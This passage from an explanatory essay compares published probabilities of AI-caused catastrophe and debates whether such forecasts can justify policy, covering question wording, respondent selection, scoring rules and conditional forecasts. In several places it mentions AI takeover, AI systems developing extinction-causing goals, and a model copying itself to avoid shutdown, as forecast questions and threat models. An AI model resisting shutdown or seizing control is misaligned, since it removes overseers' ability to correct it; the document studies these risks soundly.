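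The first results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), put the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their figure for 2030 rose by about 40% on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than they had forecast.

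The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is good evidence about forecasts that can be checked soon, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may largely be repeating an average of published human opinion. AIRO's models can also look up earlier forecasts online, which makes their broad agreement with human experts less impressive.

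### The estimates side by side

The table gives medians, except for the figures from Saeri and colleagues, which are means. One estimate, from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covers only the risk of a man-made epidemic. For that paper, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated how language models might affect this risk.

| Study | Event | Deadline | Condition | Respondents | Figure |
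|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | AI researchers | 5% |
| Kauk, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 241 AI models | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) | 2100 | None | AI experts | 3% |
| | | | | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | None | AI experts | 0.35% |
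| | | | | Superforecasters | 0.01% |
| | | 2100 | None | AI experts | 12% |
| | | | | Superforecasters | 2.13% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | None | Concerned group | 20% |
| | | | | Sceptics | 0.12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | None | Experts | 0.3% |
| | | | Slow progress | Experts | 0.08% |
| | | | Rapid progress | Experts | 1% |
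| | | 2100 | None | Experts | 5% |
| | | | Slow progress | Experts | 2% |
| | | | Rapid progress | Experts | 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | Experts | 62% |
| | | | | Superforecasters | 70% |
| | | | | Public | 35% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | No new measures | Experts | 21.5% |
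| | | | Practical measures | Experts | 12% |
| AIRO, 2026 | At least 10% of humanity killed | 2030 | None | Four AI models | 0.47% |
| | | 2100 | None | Four AI models | 12.3% |
| Biorisk study, 2025 | Man-made epidemic that kills 100,000 | Any one year | None | Biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3% |
| | | | More capable language models | Biology and biosecurity experts | 1.5% |

Comparing answers from the same respondents shows most clearly how the question affects the probability. The tournament's AI experts thought a global catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe was about 17 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030, and five times as likely by 2100 if progress was rapid as if it was slow. They put the probability of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 62% and that of the global catastrophe at 2%, a 31-fold difference.

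The largest gap between two expert panels with the same deadline is about 70-fold, from LEAP's 0.3% to the 21.5% of Saeri and colleagues. But Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic any loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy, while LEAP's definition required more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is more lenient than the tournament's.

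LEAP's question about the smaller disaster has the same $100 billion threshold, so it allows a rough check. Its experts gave a 62% chance that such a disaster would happen by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if it did, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, close to the 21.5%. The questions aren't identical, since LEAP's also counts any disaster that kills 50 people, and Saeri and colleagues asked about only one category of risk. Even so, most of the 70-fold gap seems to come from the definitions rather than disagreement about the future.

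Thresholds that mix deaths and money are hard to interpret. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues treat a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm, in effect equating one death with $100,000. LEAP equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. One of AIRO's separate questions about AI incidents equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. In the Delphi study, a disaster would therefore probably reach the financial threshold long before the death threshold, while in LEAP the reverse is likely. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks were already costing more than that each year.

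News reports often omit these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and its opening summary did not mention the alternative of financial loss. Researchers also simplify results. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI, but that was the AI experts' figure, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth of it.

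It can also be unclear what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. If terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus that kills a billion people, one forecaster may count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war and natural pandemics as large separate risks. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

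### Odds, percentages and boxes

Answers about the same event also change with how the question is asked. After the tournament, the institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference.

The odds format may not explain the whole difference, because the institute also gave the two groups different examples of familiar probabilities, but either cause would be a problem for anyone who quotes the 5%. People mostly use percentages for fairly likely events, such as a candidate winning an election, and odds for rare ones, such as winning a lottery. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

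An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most already had a view on the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% for extinction by a factor of only ten, the result would be 0.3%, which is less than the superforecasters gave. The public survey can't show how large the effect on experts would be.

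The AI Impacts surveys asked some researchers for the probability of extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and others for the probability of the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the specific one in both years. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The surveys assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that a concrete cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

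The Delphi study's answer format may have raised the probabilities. Psychologists have found that people who divide a total among several categories tend to spread it too evenly. An expert who had no idea how much harm a risk would do, and gave each of the five levels an equal share, would put 20% on "catastrophic". The highest average was 21.5%, and even with practical measures none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Experts asked for a single probability for a single event might have given lower numbers.

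Published figures can also influence people. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. Participants who knew little about the subject could easily have treated 5% as a sensible starting point.

Researchers can also misread the answers to their own questions. LEAP's first survey asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario of AI progress as the closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these predicted shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error, according to the discussion below the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

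### Who answers

More than four in five of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If people who worry about AI are more willing to answer a survey about it, the median will be too high. AI Impacts tried to limit this by keeping the invitation vague about the survey's contents, but it could not find out what the people who didn't reply thought. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15% and a median of 5%, so it directly shows only that about 7 or 8 in every 100 researchers contacted gave a figure of 5% or more.

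The tournament demanded months of work, so its participants were even less typical. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more willing to believe arguments predicting extinction.

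The Delphi study let experts nominate themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that experts may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in.

LEAP's experts gave a 5% probability of a global catastrophe by 2100, less than half of the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for nearly the same event. The institute recruited LEAP's panel differently and from a wider range of professions, which alone could explain the lower figure. The two figures therefore don't show that experts became less worried over those four years, when AI improved very quickly.

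The adversarial collaboration is the least suitable of these studies for measuring how far experts disagree, because the institute wanted two groups with widely differing views. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and people in effective altruism referred the concerned participants. The 20% and the 0.12% therefore represent two positions in the debate, and the study was not designed to measure how many people hold either.

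### The disagreement that remains

Some of the disagreement remains when people answer the same question with the same deadline. In the tournament, the AI experts' figures for 2100 were five to eight times the superforecasters'. Individuals within a group differ even more than the group medians do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation across all of LEAP's early questions was disagreement between experts, and the other half was each expert's own uncertainty.

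In 2026 the superforecasters thought the smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, at 70% against 62%, so they are not simply more optimistic about AI. In the earlier tournament, the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile civilisation is.

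One possible explanation is that the two sides expect powerful AI at different times. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) would exist by 2070. When the institute asked them to assume it would, they more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction, to about 1%.

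The adversarial collaboration found that this can't be the main reason. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The groups also understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

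The Forecasting Research Institute traced the gap to disagreements about what would happen after such AI arrives. The two groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass human abilities in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond to warnings. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

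The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought it would take very strong evidence to show that a species living all over the planet would die out within decades. The concerned participants started from the fact that humans arriving in a new place often wiped out less intelligent animals, such as the large mammals of most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. This difference may partly follow from the positions themselves, since predicting a break with all past experience requires a longer argument than predicting no break.

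The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A sceptic can therefore give a figure of 0.12% for this century and still be very concerned about AI, and many of the sceptics found their own figures worryingly high.

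The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

The forecasters' past accuracy has not settled the argument either. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's near-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But across all the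 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who had forecast well were no more likely than the rest to give high or low estimates of extinction risk.

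## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be justified well enough to guide policy?

Surveys, forecasting tournaments and AI models have given governments dozens of probabilities of AI catastrophe, but no forecaster yet has a track record that shows whose estimates to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. This argument resurfaced in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign".

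### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the lack of past cases of AI catastrophe. People have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, suggested meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison may help predict what would happen if a far more capable AI opposed humanity, but not whether one ever will.

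Astronomers can use orbital mechanics to calculate the probability of an asteroid impact, but no one has a comparable theory for AI catastrophe. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in an impact calculation, and even if the estimated date were correct, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI.

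Another reader of AI Snake Oil built a simple model by multiplying five guesses: that human-level AI arrives this century (95%), that people build powerful AI agents before they can easily make them safe (65%), that some of these agents have harmful goals (20%), that they are capable of taking over (50%), and that no friendly AI stops them (15%). The product is just under 1%. But guesses of 80%, 50%, 70% and 40% for the last four steps give about 11%, and nobody could easily refute either set.

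That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely even on a single question. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' written reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

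Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record can be a reason to trust one probability of AI catastrophe over another. In their view, skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to such a different event, and a forecaster can exaggerate rare risks for a very long time without anyone noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is political. They hold that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, because the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe do not provide that justification.

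It may be too strict to require that a probability be derived from past cases or a theory. One reader imagined many national security specialists putting the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the coming year at about 5%. They could not derive that figure in either way, but no sensible official would ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these specialists would at least have intelligence reports and troop movements as evidence.

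### How many questions would expose a bad forecaster?

The claim about track records depends on a calculation with two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of each event. F always states it. G does the same but never states a probability below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one in a million chance. The calculation assumes that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

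The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, and a score closer to zero is better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need to answer about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

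The forecasters differ only on questions where the true probability p is below G's floor, ε = 0.01.

- If the event happens, F's score minus G's is ln(p/ε). This is negative, because F gave the event a lower chance.
- If it doesn't happen, the difference is about ε − p, a small gain for F.
- F's average gain on such a question is therefore p × ln(p/ε) + ε − p.
- Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, the gain is ε²/4, or 0.000025.

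In the original example, F and G answer different questions, so each score also depends on which questions happened to be in its set. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1. At that variance, the random error in an average score shrinks to the size of F's gain after 160 million questions (0.1 / 0.000025²). The variance is actually 0.25, and it takes about two billion questions for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

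But nobody comparing two forecasters has to give them different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and the variance of the difference falls to about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of leading, the average gain must be 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of questions is:

N = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

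Only about 1,100 of those questions have a true probability below 1%, and the rest do nothing to separate the forecasters. If every question is of the useful kind, the average gain and the variance are both about ε/4:

N = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,100

With the Brier score, the two results are about 81,000 and 800. All four results are based on the assumption that the differences follow a bell curve. The differences are actually lopsided, and correcting for this raises the results by roughly a quarter.

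Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call the systematic exaggeration of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". The larger the exaggeration, the fewer forecasts it takes to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right about the odds, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Someone who regularly gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance would therefore look suspicious after a few hundred forecasts.

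Subtler errors are still hard to detect. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000, across 10,000 cells, each covering a particular area, period and range of magnitudes. They preferred the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. If the higher forecast were exactly right, the chance that more than 12 cells would have an earthquake would be only about 21%, so even 10,000 questions would usually not be enough to choose between the forecasts.

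A thousand questions is a lot for a human expert but not for an AI model. It is harder to find a thousand independent rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for skill at forecasting them to count as evidence of skill at forecasting the catastrophe. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds after the new calculation, and it has little to do with scoring rules. They favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record. Harford likewise sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses from AI, because people can observe them and they may provide evidence about the larger risks.

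Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. But the incentive depends on the scoring rule. Serafini and colleagues point out that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero does better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

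Both rules also reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 1% should report 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a source of inflated figures. But the average is the right figure for an official who multiplies the probability by the loss.

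News coverage is a worse way to judge forecasts than either rule. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that checking forecasts only against the extreme events that occurred will discredit even the most skilful forecasters, and anyone who always predicts disaster will look best by that test.

### What happens without a number

An official who rejects every probability still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety and how much on asteroids or flu. Several readers of AI Snake Oil pointed out that any choice of priorities implies a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down. They also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so their arguments against such forecasts apply to it, as they would to a claim that the risk is low.

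An official's unstated probability is unlikely to be better than an expert's stated one. *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to accept claims that turned out to be false. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

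*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities to one-off events. People reasonably call a landing on Mars by 2050 unlikely, but they would also call a landing on Pluto or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy unlikely, although the three differ greatly in likelihood. Percentages can express the difference, and a space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance.

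Alexander also points to the forecasting group Samotsvety. When it gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and a client who replaced the figure with 20% or 83% would make worse decisions. Research on geopolitical forecasts supports this. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from numerical precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But researchers could measure those gains only because they found out what happened. The studies show that precise judgements can be informative, but they don't show that a precise judgement about AI in 2100 is.

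Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that probabilities for unique events make sense, but they object that nobody has justified the ones for AI. Alexander replies that citing a leading scientist's p(doom) is a way to refer people to the scientist's arguments, just as saying "climatologists believe in global warming" refers them to climate research. The comparison is only partly fair, since a sceptic who looks into the climatologists' claim will find measurements and tested models.

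Alexander argues less convincingly that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A reader of AI Snake Oil reasoned that most possible arrangements of atoms contain no humans, so someone completely ignorant should consider doom very likely. Alexander's better point is that nobody is completely ignorant about this, because everyone knows, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

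When people state their probabilities, they can also discover disagreements they would otherwise miss. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number in very different ways, and say that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But if Khan had called herself a techno-optimist without giving a number, they might have thought she agreed with them.

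*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a hypothetical optimist who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. Because the optimist had given such an attack only a 1% chance, they raise their estimate of catastrophe a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. The pessimist had given the attack an 80% chance, so their estimate rises only to 10.2%.

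The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand by itself adds one in 100,000 to the total risk, which is ten times the one in a million the optimist started with. The post describes the change as tenfold, so the new estimate was probably meant to be one in 100,000. The error is a small argument for using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the optimist had gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

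The same post recommends following how a forecast changes. On 15 December 2021, the combined estimate of 100 forecasters on Metaculus was a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The estimate was 45% on 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This example supports using forecasts for wars, where evidence arrives every day. The evidence about AI catastrophe is much harder to interpret, and people who disagree about the risk often disagree about what would count as a warning.

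### Probability and confidence

A probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Alexander gives the example of a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. A forecaster would give heads a 50% chance in each case, despite knowing far more about the fair coin. Alexander thinks this is fine, because people can ask how well informed an estimate is.

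Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, want analysts to report their confidence in an estimate without being asked. They divide this confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much the estimate would change with further study.

In 2007 President George W. Bush faced a decision in which the strength of the evidence and the time available to gather more mattered as much as the probability. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told him that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence, because the agency had found no other part of the programme. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more.

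Barack Obama was less certain whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas he remembered the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons. By the time Obama ordered the raid in spring 2011, the CIA had run out of useful ways to investigate, and waiting risked losing the target.

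To test whether officials use such information, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 people at the US National War College three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue. They randomly varied the probability of success and the three kinds of confidence. All four affected the officials' answers. When analysts said that more investigation could change their estimate, the officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When more investigation was unlikely to change the estimate, disagreement among the analysts raised support for waiting from 4.31 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale.

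Narayanan and Kapoor cite this research and say that AI forecasts rest on unreliable evidence and that opinion about them varies widely. They don't discuss the third part, how much new information would change the estimates, which may favor using the forecasts. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected even one of their best test questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them. If further study will change so little, an official gains little by waiting for the experts to agree. The experiment suggests that many officials would wait anyway.

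A fuller AI forecast might read: "The probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, but there is almost no direct evidence for this figure. Informed people's estimates range from under 1% to over 20%, and a year of study is unlikely to narrow that range much." An official could defend this more easily than 5% alone, having already disclosed the weaknesses a critic would point out.

### An asteroid does not read the forecast

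Even a well-calibrated probability of AI catastrophe could mislead a government, because it already includes a guess about what governments will do. A reader of AI Snake Oil illustrated this by comparing three risks.

Astronomers calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes. If they announced a probability of zero because they were sure a space agency would deflect it, a government might cancel the mission and bring the danger back. Climate scientists can't leave human action out altogether, because people cause the warming, but they can describe a world in which emissions continue and nobody makes a special effort to cut them.

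Such a baseline is harder to describe for AI, because without human activity there is no AI and no risk. A forecaster could imagine companies making AI more capable without making it safer, but some safety work is part of ordinary development because companies want products that are reliable and do what customers ask. Another reader objected that engineers routinely separate safety from function, and that commercial motives don't guarantee enough safety. That seems right, but a forecaster still wouldn't know how much safety work to assume.

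Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 10% without strict rules and 1% with them. One thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will adopt the rules, and so gives an overall risk of 1.9%. The other thinks the chance is 10%, and gives 9.1%. Their figures differ almost fivefold even though they agree about the technology. If an official reads the 1.9%, decides that the risk is too low to need strict rules and drops them, the risk rises to 10%.

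### Do conditional forecasts solve the problem?

One remedy is to ask for the probability of a catastrophe under stated policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did this for man-made epidemics. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they were asked to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies had to stop users from getting round their models' restrictions and firms that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

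This is much more useful to an official than a p(doom), because it links a change in risk to something a government can require. It may also hold even if the starting figure is wrong. If the experts exaggerated every probability tenfold, the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* thinks decision makers would mostly rather hear what halves the odds than argue over whether they are 27.45%.

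However, the probability of catastrophe given a policy can differ from the policy's effect on that probability. People in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, although hospitals save lives. Similarly, governments might adopt strict AI rules only after a frightening accident, so a forecaster could reasonably think catastrophe more likely in a world with strict rules. Forecasters should therefore be asked how likely catastrophe would be if the government imposed the rules and everything else stayed the same. Even then, nobody can fully check their answers afterwards, because the world will follow only one of the policies.

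Researchers can check some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. A nonprofit called Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four).

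The virologists' predictions, 30% and 40%, were furthest from the outcome, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Before they knew the outcome, the forecasters had put the chance of a large man-made outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, perhaps partly because they had seen one another's.

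Such a small change was reasonable because the trial had too few successes to rule out a meaningful benefit from the language models, and later models are far more capable. The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. Conditional forecasts like this provide an agreed way to update the figure on new evidence, which a bare p(doom) lacks. They don't justify the 0.3% itself, and how likely success in a laboratory is to lead to a deadly outbreak is still a matter of judgement.

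### Choosing a policy without one probability

Sometimes an official only needs to know whether the probability of a catastrophe is above a certain level. If a policy costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability is above C / (r × L).

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Modest safeguards that cost $10 billion and cut the risk by a tenth are worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Severe restrictions that cost $5 trillion and halve the risk are better than doing nothing only if the probability is above 10%. The main panels' median estimates for a global catastrophe by 2100 range from about 2% to 12%. With these invented costs, any estimate in that range would justify the safeguards, but only those above 10% would justify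 the restrictions. An official still has to estimate how well each policy works, which may be no easier than estimating the risk.

Another approach is to look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the risk turns out to be. Analysts call this robust decision making, and they use it under "deep uncertainty", when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. They test each policy against many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. One common measure is regret, the amount by which a policy does worse than the best available policy in the same future. For the invented policies above, the regrets in billions of dollars are:

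| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 90 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Modest safeguards | 9 | 0 | 3,010 | 3,010 |
| Severe restrictions | 4,995 | 4,590 | 0 | 4,995 |

An official who wants to minimise the largest regret would choose the safeguards, without having to decide which level of risk is most likely. But if the official adds a future in which the risk is 50%, the safeguards' largest regret rises to $15 trillion and the severe restrictions become the best choice. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include still requires a judgement about probability, so the method reduces the need for such judgements but doesn't remove it.

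Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) and research to reduce uncertainty. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of that essay, lists four kinds of resilience policy. Three are protecting democratic institutions, building the technical skills that defences require, and taking measures that help however AI develops. The other assumes that AI stays under human control, so it wouldn't help if the risk is high.

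Resilience also has a political weakness. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, partly because rules for AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that a government may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies this principle to AI, arguing that governments should urgently investigate and invest in precautions if there is "even a 1% chance" that within a decade people will develop a technology they can't be confident of surviving. The argument is the same whether the true figure is 2% or 40%. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can still reject the premise, and the 1% threshold also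 needs some justification.

The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions can also be dangerous. Restrictions on AI could delay medical treatments or leave a few companies in control of the technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. If a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it may be unable either to restrict AI or to leave it alone. To choose, it has to compare the two dangers, which requires the probabilities that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

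The objection is much weaker against cheap precautions that a government can reverse, such as research. Gowers didn't know how worried to be about AI, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes seemed high enough that he wanted more people thinking about the question. A ban on training larger models would need a much stronger case.

People who disagree about such a ban often disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, because a restriction takes away people's freedom on the basis of a belief they may reasonably reject. Supporters of precaution put it on the developers, because a catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to take the risk. Both sides appeal to consent, and a more accurate probability would not show which is right.

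## Could AI have its own Torino scale?

Officials might be able to rank AI risk on a scale of levels even if they can't agree on a probability of catastrophe. At least two Torino-style scales have been proposed for AI, and AI companies already compare their models with thresholds that don't depend on such a probability. The Torino scale combines the chance of an impact with its energy, both of which astronomers can calculate. Nobody can calculate the equivalents for AI, so each proposal substitutes something else.

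### Six colours for every catastrophe

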